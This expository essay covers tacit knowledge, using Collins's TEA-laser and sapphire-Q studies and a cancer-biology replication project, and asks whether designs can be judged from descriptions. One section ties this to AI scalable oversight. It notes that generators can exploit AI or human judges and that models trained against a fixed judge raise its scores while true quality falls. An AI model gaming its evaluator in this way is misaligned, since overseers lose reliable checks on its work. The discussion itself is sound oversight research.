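# Tacit knowledge and why some designs can only be judged by building them

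## What tacit knowledge is, and what it means to judge a design on paper

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it fully into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, but sociologists of science have found it in laboratories too. Harry Collins, who studied physicists in the 1970s, recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody could make a new type of laser work without first spending time in a laboratory that already had one. Drawing partly on interviews with nuclear weapons designers, MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that their work also depends on know-how that documents and computer codes do not contain.

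These findings are about making things. Judging from a description whether a thing will work is a separate problem, which engineers, funders and regulators face whenever they have to approve a design that nobody has built, including one produced by an AI system. People easily confuse the claim that a skill is hard to pass on in writing with the claim that a design is hard to judge on paper, because the same missing know-how could explain both. Most of the classic evidence is about passing on skills.

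### Explicit and tacit knowledge

In their chapter on weapons, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that someone can formulate in words or symbols, and that people can therefore store, copy and send by impersonal means, such as a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has formulated completely in this way, and that perhaps nobody can, so impersonal means alone will not transfer it. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of no textbook on the subject. Parents show a child what to do, and the child learns slowly by making mistakes.

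The "perhaps" in the definition allows for tacit knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Codification means making such knowledge explicit, for instance by writing a manual or finding a measurement that replaces a craftsman's eye. Until knowledge is codified, it lasts only as long as people practise it. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint. The archaeologists didn't have sufficient instructions to follow, and nobody can be certain that they work the stone as their ancestors did.

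The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who set it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed it up in the well-known line "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the reasoning more clearly, by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts to keep it going, knowing those acts only through what they achieve together. Attending to them directly spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke. On this account, skilled people may be unable to explain a skill even if they try, because describing its parts means attending to what the skill requires them to take for granted.

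Polanyi allowed that an outside observer can identify some of the parts of a skill. Motion studies identify muscular acts that the performer could not have named, and trainers use the results. But learning the parts does not teach a pupil how to combine them. Polanyi gave the same answer to the objection that people plainly do teach skills. A teacher's instructions always leave a gap, and a successful pupil closes it by discovering something the teacher could not say.

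The bicycle also shows how much a written rule can differ from the practice it describes. According to Polanyi's formula for keeping one's balance, a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v should steer toward the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius r ∝ v²/α. Nobody calculates this while riding. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, called the account wrong, citing a 1988 study by Doyle of the tracks that wet tyres leave on a dry surface. Riders entering a turn quickly first steer briefly away from it, although most of them believe the opposite. The tracks show that competent riders can be mistaken about their own method, but they do not by themselves refute a rule for catching a fall, because they concern the start of a turn. Gourlay also fairly complains that writers often use "tacit knowledge" merely as a new name for something unexplained.

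Polanyi applied the same analysis to judging. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. Identifying an insect specimen likewise takes years of practice, much of it under a teacher. One of Polanyi's examples is Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who in 1945 gave a Soviet courier, Harry Gold, a written description of the atomic bomb. Fuchs later hesitated over photographs of Gold and recognised him only from a film of Gold walking about.

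If Polanyi is right about diagnosis, reviewing designs may also be a tacit skill. That would not necessarily mean the reviewer must be able to make the thing under review. Doctors learn to recognise a disease by examining patients, without needing to have had it themselves. The doctor and the insect specialist both have long exposure to real cases, which someone who has only read about the subject lacks.

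### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Polanyi wrote mostly about the act of knowing. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) focused instead on what stops knowledge from being explicit, and sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds on that basis.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could tell others but does not. The person may be keeping a secret, but often they do not know what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Henry (2011), in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, gives the example of a doctor who is running late and does not notice that the patient is annoyed. The patient could say so in one sentence but does not. Collins classes much of what the laser builders learned from one another as relational tacit knowledge.

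Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and the brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living or working among its members. A cyclist needs it to ride in traffic, where the right move depends on what other road users expect, which differs from country to country. Another of Collins's examples, baking, is closer to judging designs. Machines can do much of what a master baker does, but in Collins's view, deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on collective knowledge.

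| Kind | Why it stays tacit | Example | Could someone make it explicit, according to Collins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has told it | A patient's unspoken annoyance | Yes, at least a piece at a time |
| Somatic | It lies in the workings of the body | Balancing on a bicycle | Yes in principle, for instance as a formula or a machine |
| Collective | People gain it by belonging to a community | Riding in traffic | No, "as far as we can foresee" |

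The "yes" for somatic knowledge needs qualification because Collins counts knowledge as explicit if someone can build a machine that does the job. By that standard, a robot quick enough to ride by Polanyi's formula would make balance less tacit. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objected that such a robot changes nothing about what a human rider knows. On this reading, Collins has described the task but not the rider's knowledge. The objection matters for anyone who has to approve a design, because they may be unable to use a rule that a machine can use.

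The "no" for collective knowledge is the most contested part of the scheme. Taber, in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013), argued that if people can pick up the cues for how to behave, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), argued that Collins's evidence shows people interacting but does not establish that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. In the 2010 book, Collins treats fluent language as a central case of collective knowledge and says that nobody knew how to build a machine that could even mimic such knowledge. Language models now write fluent prose, so the claim about mimicry no longer holds for language.

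Taber also doubted that people learn to cycle chiefly from others. Advice and encouragement help, but Taber thought learners improve mainly by wobbling and correcting in response to what the bicycle does. Practice therefore gives learners the company of people who already know how and the reaction of the object itself, neither of which they get from reading. An outsider can find that company by visiting a workshop, but it is harder to learn how an object reacts when nobody has built it yet.

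In practice the three kinds mostly occur together, and Collins observes that they feel alike to the person experiencing them. Newcomers whose apparatus doesn't work can't tell from the failure whether they lack information that somebody forgot to mention or a skill that takes ten years to learn.

### Paper review and build test

Paper review means judging a design from its description, calculations and simulations, without building it. A build test means building all or part of the design and seeing whether it works. A computer simulation counts as paper review, no matter how detailed it is, because it contains only what somebody has already made explicit.

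The British microchip VIPER, whose story MacKenzie tells, was an attempt to take paper review as far as possible. Manufacturers tested other microprocessors repeatedly, but such chips are too complex for any set of tests to cover every case. VIPER's developers, at a Ministry of Defence laboratory, set out to specify mathematically how the chip should behave and then prove that the detailed design met the specification. The press called the chip mathematically perfect. By the end of 1990, computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, had sharply criticised the claim of proof, and a businessman who had licensed the technology was preparing to sue the ministry.

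The difficulty of writing down a skill and the difficulty of judging a design need separate treatment because neither implies the other. Cycling is hard to put into words, but any bystander can see whether the rider stays up. The design of the VIPER chip was explicit down to the last connection, yet experts could still disagree about whether anyone had shown it to be correct.

A reviewer can go wrong by rejecting a design that would have worked or by passing one that fails. The second mistake usually comes to light, sometimes after serious harm. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Investigators pointed to an error of 0.0001 percent in how one part of the radar software represented time. MacKenzie adds that assumptions about how soldiers would operate the system and the late arrival of corrected software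 also contributed. Patriot was already in service, so even building a system does not settle every question about it, because a test shows how the system behaves only under the conditions tested.

When reviewers reject a good design, the mistake usually goes unnoticed because nobody builds it. They therefore hear far more about bad designs they approved than about good ones they rejected, which gives them reason to become cautious.

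How often approved designs fail depends on how many of the submitted designs would work, as well as on the reviewer's skill. Suppose one design in ten would work, and a reviewer passes 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of a hundred designs, the reviewer passes nine that work and nine that do not. The reviewer has judged 90 of the hundred correctly, but half of the approved designs will fail.

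### Why the supervision of AI relies on checking

The generator–verifier gap is how much easier it is to judge a piece of work than to produce it. The gap is wide for a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. A wide gap lets people supervise work they could not have done themselves, and much thinking about supervising AI relies on this. An overseer, the person or group that must approve, reject or correct what an AI system proposes, cannot redo the work of a faster or more capable system. The overseer can only check it, which helps only if checking is reliable and easier than doing the work.

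Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes it as giving accurate training supervision to increasingly powerful models, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) includes tasks beyond the human judge's abilities. One well-known proposal is debate, in which two AI models defend different answers before a judge, who does far less work than solving the problem would take. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* points out that debate assumes one of the two models is arguing for the correct answer.

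*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good checker. Its verdicts must track the truth, running it must take far less effort than producing a candidate, and it must resist exploitation by the generator. The paper finds such checkers only in formal domains, namely mathematical proof, program execution, and games with fixed rules. Human raters and AI judges both fail the last requirement under enough pressure. A bridge or a new laser lies outside the formal domains, although parts of its design, such as the arithmetic, may fall within them.

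The same paper quantifies how much is lost with an imperfect judge. Suppose a model produces N candidates and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, so that ρ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The expected gain from choosing is then ρ times a perfect judge's gain. In simulations with 4,096 candidates, a judge with ρ = 0.5 obtained 50.2 percent of the perfect judge's gain. Adding candidates raises the gain for both judges but doesn't change the ratio between them. The problem is worse when a model trains against a fixed judge. In work by Gao and colleagues (2023), which the paper cites, the judge's scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

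Formal work on oversight usually assumes a well-informed overseer. In the protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the overseer has a description of the computation to be done and lacks only the power to carry it out. The paper leaves for future work the case in which the overseer has no such description, as when people train an AI system on a task they cannot perform. Judging a physical design on paper can come close to that case. The drawings may be complete and every calculation correct, while the overseer has no procedure for deciding whether the design would work once built. An experienced builder might see the problem at once and be unable to explain it. Supervision by checking assumes that the overseer can do without the builder's experience, and that assumption fails if checking needs knowledge that comes only from building.

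## The TEA laser, which no one built from written sources alone

The classic evidence about what builders know from experience comes from physicists who tried to copy a laser. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced a new design from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to the British laboratories that wanted one.

Collins was arguing with other sociologists, who mapped scientific communities by counting citations and sending out questionnaires. Those methods suit knowledge that comes in separate items, each with a source that a respondent can name. Collins thought that much of what scientists learn is more like a language or a skill. A pupil may remember the week a teacher explained how to solve equations, but there was no week when anyone taught the pupil the basics of using symbols, such as that x means the same in chalk as in print. Collins chose to study a piece of apparatus because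 he could see whether a laboratory had acquired the skill of building it.

### Why the laser was hard to build

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", and the laser produces a beam of infrared radiation from carbon dioxide gas. An electrical discharge puts energy into the gas molecules, which release it as the beam. Gas at higher pressure contains more molecules and can store more energy, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to raise the pressure. This was difficult because the discharge has to spread evenly through the gas. Above a few torr (atmospheric pressure is about 760), it usually collapses into an arc, a narrow channel like a spark, and most of the gas receives no energy.

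The Canadian inventors avoided arcs by using pulses of current too short for an arc to develop. They also sent the current across the laser instead of along it, so that it had only a few centimetres of gas to cross, which kept the voltage manageable. In their early "pin-bar" laser, the current ran between a row of pins and a metal bar. In the later "double discharge" lasers, a preliminary discharge ionised the gas and triggered the main pulse.

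Collins called the inventors' laboratory "Origin". It was in Quebec, and the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium holds a prototype from the defence research establishment at Valcartier. The laser first worked early in 1968, but Canada kept it secret until Origin announced it in early 1970. At that time, nobody else had operated a gas laser at a pressure above about half an atmosphere.

The equipment needed to copy a TEA laser cost only £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Anyone who had already built a pin-bar laser could make another in a few days. A double discharge laser might take several weeks, because some of its parts needed complicated machining.

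### How Collins traced the know-how

In the summer of 1971, some months before anyone could buy a TEA laser, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He used snowball sampling, asking each laboratory for the names of others. The seven were a government defence laboratory that he called "Grimbledon", another government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed their members at length and looked at their apparatus. Later he interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories through which the design had reached Britain.

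Snowball sampling could have missed a laboratory that had built the laser by reading alone, because it might have had no contacts who could name it. Such a laboratory would have refuted Collins, so he looked for one by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, going through research grant applications, and searching for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire found three laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one, and he already knew about all of them.

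Success meant building a laser that worked. In his Physics Today interview, Collins recalled that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody needed to argue about whether a laser worked, whereas physicists did argue about whether the gravitational-wave detectors he studied next worked.

### What moved between laboratories

No one Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Publications were mostly useful for finding out what others had done. British physicists first learned of the laser from a short item in *New Scientist* about a "Plywood Laser", one version of which had a plywood box as its cavity. The first full journal article followed in June 1970 and gave more detail, but not enough for anyone to build the laser.

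Apart from Origin, the laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Collins counted twelve transfers of information that laboratories had used to build their early lasers. Four of them involved people moving, as visiting fellows, as students on placement, or to work at the source laboratory for a time. Attempts that followed a visit often failed, and the builders went back for more visits and calls.

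Every laboratory that passed on the skill had already built a working laser. Two respondents described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had not built one, and both attempts failed. Collins concluded that the knowledge could not be separated from the person who had it. Two reports from learners who failed are thin support for such a general claim, and the go-betweens may have been unable to answer questions that came up during the work. Still, both learners failed despite having the particulars and a person to ask.

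Another British group, which entered the field too late for the sample, built what its members thought was an exact copy of a working laser. It did not work, and they gave up, unable to explain why. The most natural explanation is that the copy differed from the original in some way nobody noticed, but the lasers were also erratic. Another respondent told Collins that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the machines worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If each day's result were independent of the last, such a laser would fail five days running about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a group could abandon a copy that was no worse than the original.

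### The short lead and the banister rail

Two construction details show what the builders were missing. The first is the length of the lead connecting a large capacitor, which stores the electrical charge, to the laser's upper electrode. Collins told Physics Today that people who worked only from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

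The lead's length matters because a longer lead has more inductance, the tendency of a conductor to oppose a change in the current through it. When a voltage V acts on a lead of inductance L, the current starts to rise at the rate V/L. In a simple circuit without losses, a capacitor of capacitance C delivers its peak current after a time of (π/2)√(LC), so quadrupling the inductance doubles that time. The laser depended on a pulse too quick for an arc to form. A circuit diagram shows the lead as a line between two symbols, and the length of that line has no meaning.

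This example comes from Collins's later accounts, but the 1974 paper describes a similar one. A scientist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a component that people then thought insignificant. The scientist said that only previous experience had made it possible to see this.

Some builders got the lead right without knowing that it mattered, because they copied a working laser that had a short one. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubted that this is knowledge at all, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. The objection is fair, and it makes the practical problem worse. A newcomer or a reviewer can ask an experienced builder about something the builder knows but hasn't written down, but these builders could not have told them that the lead mattered.

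The other detail concerns the electrodes of one double discharge laser. The laboratory that supplied the design gave others a set of equations for the curved surfaces, known as Rogowski profiles, and the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had cut them roughly from templates and finished them with a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well, so the description had included a requirement that did not exist, whereas the description of the lead had left one out. Collins estimated that the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

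### Building a second laser

Collins continued to study how physicists built TEA lasers. He and the physicist R. G. Harrison published *Building a TEA Laser* in 1975. *Changing Order* (Collins, 1985) includes the laser as one of three case studies of how scientists repeat experiments. A scientist who had already built a working laser set out to build a second like it, and Collins helped with the physical work. Even with instructions and previous experience, the scientist had trouble getting the new laser to work.

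Secrecy and lack of contact cannot explain the difficulty in this case, because the same person built both lasers. The more likely explanation is that a working laser shows only that one combination of parts and positions succeeds. It does not show which of its features the success depends on, and the builder of a second laser is bound to change some of them.

Labinger (1995), in *Science as Culture*, made a related criticism as a practising chemist. No two experiments are identical, so scientists repeat them largely to find out which features are essential. Labinger thought the scientist's quoted remarks showed this aim, and that Collins had played it down and instead emphasised scientists' wish to show competence and pursue personal agendas. If Labinger is right, the trouble with the second laser was partly a way of learning something that could not have been learned from the first. It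 was also a single episode, and Collins was one of the builders.

### How much the failures prove

Scientists deliberately left some information out of their articles. A member of Origin told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some respondents thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. Scientists could be just as guarded in person. One claimed to have always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A common tactic was to answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, which works because visitors do not know what they need to ask.

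The failure to build a TEA laser from articles like these is weak evidence that no one could have written a better article. Collins has described the literature in different ways. In 2021 he told Physics Today that there had been "very good information in the journals", which would make the failures more striking. But in 1974 he wrote that the early articles, at least, "were intended as priority claims and little else". The 1974 description deserves more weight because he wrote it while the work was still going on.

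Rivalry also affected who learned from whom. Eight of the twenty-one possible pairs of British laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser, and when Collins told them about it, they made no new contacts. Grimbledon helped the others readily, apparently because it was too far ahead to feel threatened. Eleven of the twelve transfers grew out of some existing relationship. One North American link existed because a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. Even when knowledge passes only between friends, people may still be able to write it down.

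Concealment does not explain everything. Collins found no sign of industrial or military secrecy about the laser's design in Britain, and no one could have been hiding the importance of the transformer, because people thought it was unimportant. Collins argued that failures after visits were inevitable because the source laboratories did not understand their own lasers, and the second laser described in *Changing Order* supports his argument.

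The numbers are small, and Collins reported only that "several" attempts from written sources failed, without saying how many. If five out of five had failed, for example, the result would still be compatible at the usual 95 percent level with a true success rate as high as 45 percent. Attempts after visits often failed too, and without counts for both groups, no one can say how much a visit improved a laboratory's chances.

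The search for isolated laboratories was also less thorough than it first appears. The questionnaire found three of the seven known laboratories, the grant applications found four, and the citations found one. If each check would have found an isolated laboratory at the same rate, and the checks were independent, all three would have missed it about one time in five (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21). This calculation is rough, but an isolated laboratory could have succeeded without being noticed.

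Collins found only that, as the design spread among people trying to copy it, no one had yet built the laser from publications alone. He did not say that doing so was impossible, and he allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything. He noted that Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser.

He also admitted that the case was untypical and probably unusually good for his argument. The field was so new that physicists had not learned the relevant craft in their training, and because the work was experimental, much of the tacit knowledge took the form of visible objects. In an established field, readers already have the craft, and a short article may be all they need. Collins nevertheless extended the conclusion to all science, including theory, but he based this on philosophical argument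 rather than on the laser. That the case was untypical weakens his argument less when the question is how to judge a new design, because often nobody has been trained in the craft it requires.

The best test of the inference would be a description whose authors held nothing back, and the *Review of Scientific Instruments* had published one by 1974. It contained scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making the tool that machined the electrodes. When Collins was writing, an American university laboratory had started to build from it. Its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call they decided to have an outside contractor make the electrodes in graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work.

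The telephone call can be read either way. Even with full instructions, the builders did not know how far to trust the numbers. But at that point they needed only a phone call, not a month in someone else's laboratory, and the authors could have put the answer in the article. Builders went on trying to collect what they had learned. *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (Maggs, 1976) describes a laser designed to bring together all the knowledge and experience of such lasers that existed in 1974.

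### What people judged in advance

The study contains much less evidence on whether anyone could have judged the design on paper. In its clearest example, people wrongly rejected the design before the first laser existed. They assured the inventors, in writing and in conversation, that the principle could not possibly work. The inventors carried on by trial and error, and their success seems to have surprised almost everyone.

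It is hard to know how much weight to give the assurances. Collins did not report who gave them, how many people did or why. Pessimism was also sensible at the time. Many laboratories were trying to raise the pressure of gas lasers, and a critic who predicted that each would fail to reach atmospheric pressure would usually have been right. Collins studied the TEA laser because it succeeded. His study leaves out the schemes that sceptics correctly dismissed, so it cannot show how often sceptics were wrong.

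In late 1969 the inventors submitted their first article to a journal, which rejected it because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. The laser had already been working for well over a year, so the referee misjudged its importance, not whether it would work. A few years later, about thirteen papers citing the original published article were appearing every quarter.

The inventors were not much better at predicting their own results. The double discharge laser began as an attempt to improve the pin-bar model by replacing its pins with rows of fins, which worked poorly. The builders guessed that the electric field might be too uniform, so they added trigger wires to disturb it. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they expected. One builder told Collins of having four theories about how the lasers worked, all contradicting one another.

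People who could build the laser therefore could not always predict what a change would do. The laboratories copying them had a different problem. If an experienced builder has know-how that the drawings lack, putting that builder on the review panel may help. It helps much less when the builders themselves have four incompatible theories, because then the only way to find out what a change will do is to build the laser with it.

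The best example in the study of experience improving someone's judgement is the scientist at Origin who recognised the importance of the transformer. But the scientist was explaining why an existing laser worked, which is easier than predicting whether an unbuilt one will work. Experience could also mislead. The laboratory that supplied the electrode equations had a working laser, yet it gave other builders the impression that the shapes had to be accurate. Nobody submitted the banister rail for approval, but a reviewer who relied on that laboratory's advice would have rejected it.

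## Why written descriptions leave out what matters

The laboratories that failed to copy the TEA laser lacked some details because other physicists withheld them, and other details because nobody knew they mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) distinguished five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person but leave out of their papers. His example was a measurement that a Russian team had been reporting for about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it.

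### The Russian measurements

An object that goes on ringing for a long time after a blow loses little energy with each vibration. Its quality factor, or Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses in one cycle. If it vibrates at frequency f, the ringing falls to about 37 percent of its starting amplitude after a time τ = Q/(πf). The sapphire crystals in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 4 × 10⁸ gives a τ of about 53 minutes. (Collins writes that the ringing can take tens of years to die down, which does not fit his own figures.)

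Physicists wanted to make the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors from a material with a high Q, because a mirror that rings with a very pure tone adds less noise at the frequencies where they look for waves. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ in sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 no one outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷.

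To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder, 5 to 10 centimetres long, in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks how fast the vibration dies away. Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(apparatus)

If the Western crystals were as good as the best Russian ones, a reading of 5 × 10⁷ means that seven-eighths of the lost energy was going into the apparatus.

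A low reading could therefore mean poor sapphire or a poor measurement. Collins calls the general problem the experimenter's regress: people trust a result only if the experiment was done well, and they think it was done well only if it gave the right result. Physicists could partly escape the regress here because mistakes mostly make Q look too low. Many faults can drain energy from a crystal, but very few can accidentally feed energy into it at 40,000 cycles a second. Someone who had never touched a crystal could therefore have worked out that the Western failures were weak evidence against the Russian claim. But a reader could not work out whether the Russians were honest and careful, and Western physicists knew little about how to rank Russian research groups.

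The Glasgow group began exchanging visits with Moscow in the summer of 1998. Some of its members spent a week there, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have a Q of 10⁸. Over three weeks the group hung it in 20 different ways and never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said.

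Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory over a week and measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which ruled out the possibility that only special Russian crystals would work. A member of the group who had worked with Checkhov then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

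Collins blames missing know-how for at least some of the 20-year delay. The Cold War also limited contact, and the Russians had done nothing to dispel the idea that their crystals came from military work. In a brief report in July 1999, an Australian group said it had repeated the results independently, using tungsten wire instead of thread. If it did, a visit was not the only way to learn the method.

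### What a reviewer could find out by asking

Concealed knowledge is what authors could write down but don't, because they want to protect a trick or the journal has no room. The Glasgow group used to pump air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov took half as long and accepted a pressure ten to a hundred times higher, since he could still learn most of what he needed. He saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Readers would not have learned this from a paper, because scientists seldom report the pressure of their exploratory runs. A reviewer can ask for such details, which the author may or may not share, and a funder or regulator can insist on them.

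In mismatched salience, the author and the reader pay attention to different features of the same apparatus. This happened in Glasgow with the length of the thread. A thread of length L has its own frequencies of vibration, spaced v/2L apart, where v is the speed of a wave along it. If one of them is close to the crystal's frequency, energy drains into the thread. Checkhov used a very short thread, which spaces the frequencies widely and makes a match less likely. The Glasgow group had used threads about as long as those planned for the full-sized detectors, a sensible choice for another purpose. Braginsky's book included a diagram with a very short thread, but readers could easily have taken it as schematic.

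Checkhov could have given the length of the thread in a few seconds. Thinking to ask for it is harder, because a new experiment has an indefinite number of features that might matter. Reviewers who have worked with similar apparatus are more likely to ask about the right ones.

Ostensive knowledge has to be shown, because words, diagrams and photographs do not convey it. For example, grease between the thread and the crystal reduces friction, and Braginsky's book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, but the right amount cannot be described exactly. With too little grease the thread sticks and slips, and with too much the crystal wobbles. When Collins watched a run that gave a slightly low Q, the experimenter thought the band of grease had looked too thin, judging only from experience. An author can answer a question about the right amount only by demonstrating it, which is impossible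 if nobody has built the design yet.

Checkhov also greased thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people's skin produced suitable grease, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) tells the story as if this trick solved the mystery. In Collins's account, Checkhov used skin grease and lard interchangeably, and the group learned about both along with the thread, the clamp and the vacuum.

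Unrecognized knowledge is a habit whose importance nobody has noticed, like the short lead that some laser builders copied. In the working-paper version, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins gives the example of Stradivari's varnish, which he passed on to his apprentices and whose importance had only just been discovered. Asking the author which habits matter does not help, because the author does not know. A reviewer could ask what the builders have always done the same way and then have them vary it, but that would be an experiment rather than a paper review.

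Collins calls the last kind uncognized or uncognizable knowledge. People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and he thinks parts of experimental work are similar. The double name reflects a dispute over whether science will ever explain such abilities. Nobody can get this knowledge by asking, but a reviewer trained in the same field already has it. Collins found no sign that any of it passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, which already shared a broad "language of science". A reviewer from a distant field is more likely to lack it.

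The five kinds overlap in practice. Collins put the greasing under three of them. He also sorted the details after the Glasgow group had succeeded, and before that the group knew only that its readings were low. The scheme is therefore more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for working out what a reviewer should ask.

### Knowing how hard a result was to get

The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, said the group had mainly learned patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would carry on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts.

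That kind of patience makes sense only if you believe a higher reading is possible. The Glasgow group came to believe this after a few days in Moscow, without having seen a higher reading, and the mix-up over the piece of sapphire did not change their minds. Collins remarks that a similar sequence of events would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim. Donald's confidence rested partly on Checkhov's character, but he also recalled that when Checkhov said a change would make the reading worse, they tried it and it did. Successful predictions like these are better evidence than an impression of honesty, but they show that Checkhov understood the apparatus, not that sapphire could reach 4 × 10⁸.

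People who cannot visit don't have that reason to keep trying, so Collins proposed that papers state how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and an experienced team now needs about 7 runs for each new sample.

The success rate affects how strongly failures count against a claim. If runs are independent and one in seven succeeds, 20 failures in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time, and a newcomer would have good reason to doubt the claim. If one in 165 succeeds, 20 failures in a row would happen about 89 percent of the time and would be little reason for doubt. Real runs are not independent, because people learn as they go, but the difference is large enough that the point still holds. The proposal would add only a few sentences to a paper, though Collins conceded that, under existing conventions, authors who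 admitted such difficulties would look weak.

### Repeating experiments in biology

Sapphire is a single case, and Collins chose it because the measurement was difficult. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not design a complete protocol for any of the 193 from the paper alone. For 17 experiments they needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers and cell density. For 39 they needed what they classed as strong or extreme clarification. In one of the worst cases, the paper did not say how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse or exactly which days they took measurements.

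Most of these gaps look like concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, because the original authors could have filled them. When the team asked for help, the authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32 percent. One reply to a request for details was that "a standard procedure was used", which does not help a laboratory whose standard procedure is different.

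The next stage tested review on paper more directly. The team wrote full protocols for 87 experiments, and expert reviewers approved them before any work began. The journal always invited at least one original author to take part. The team started 76 of the experiments, and only 25 ran without changes to the protocol. Of the other 51, 30 needed minor changes, such as a different concentration of an antibody, and 21 needed moderate to extreme changes. The team made all the necessary changes in only 21 of these 51 experiments.

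In one experiment, the approved plan required at least 80 percent of a batch of cancer cells to carry an added gene. The team never reached that level, even after trying new cells and changes that the original authors suggested, and eventually gave up. In another experiment, the mice did not develop the tumours that the next step required.

Errington and colleagues could not say in general why protocols failed. The original authors might have left something out, the new team might have made a mistake, or the original finding might have been wrong. The reviewers were judging whether each experiment would be a fair test and did not promise that it would run exactly as written. Even so, expert approval was a poor guide to whether the procedure would work unaltered.

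Some objections occurred to the reviewers only after they had seen the results. The team repeating a study of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, could not get all the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers raised no concern until the results did not match the original, when they pointed to the different cell lines as a possible reason. Only a further experiment could show whether they had missed something important the first time or were looking for a way to save the original finding.

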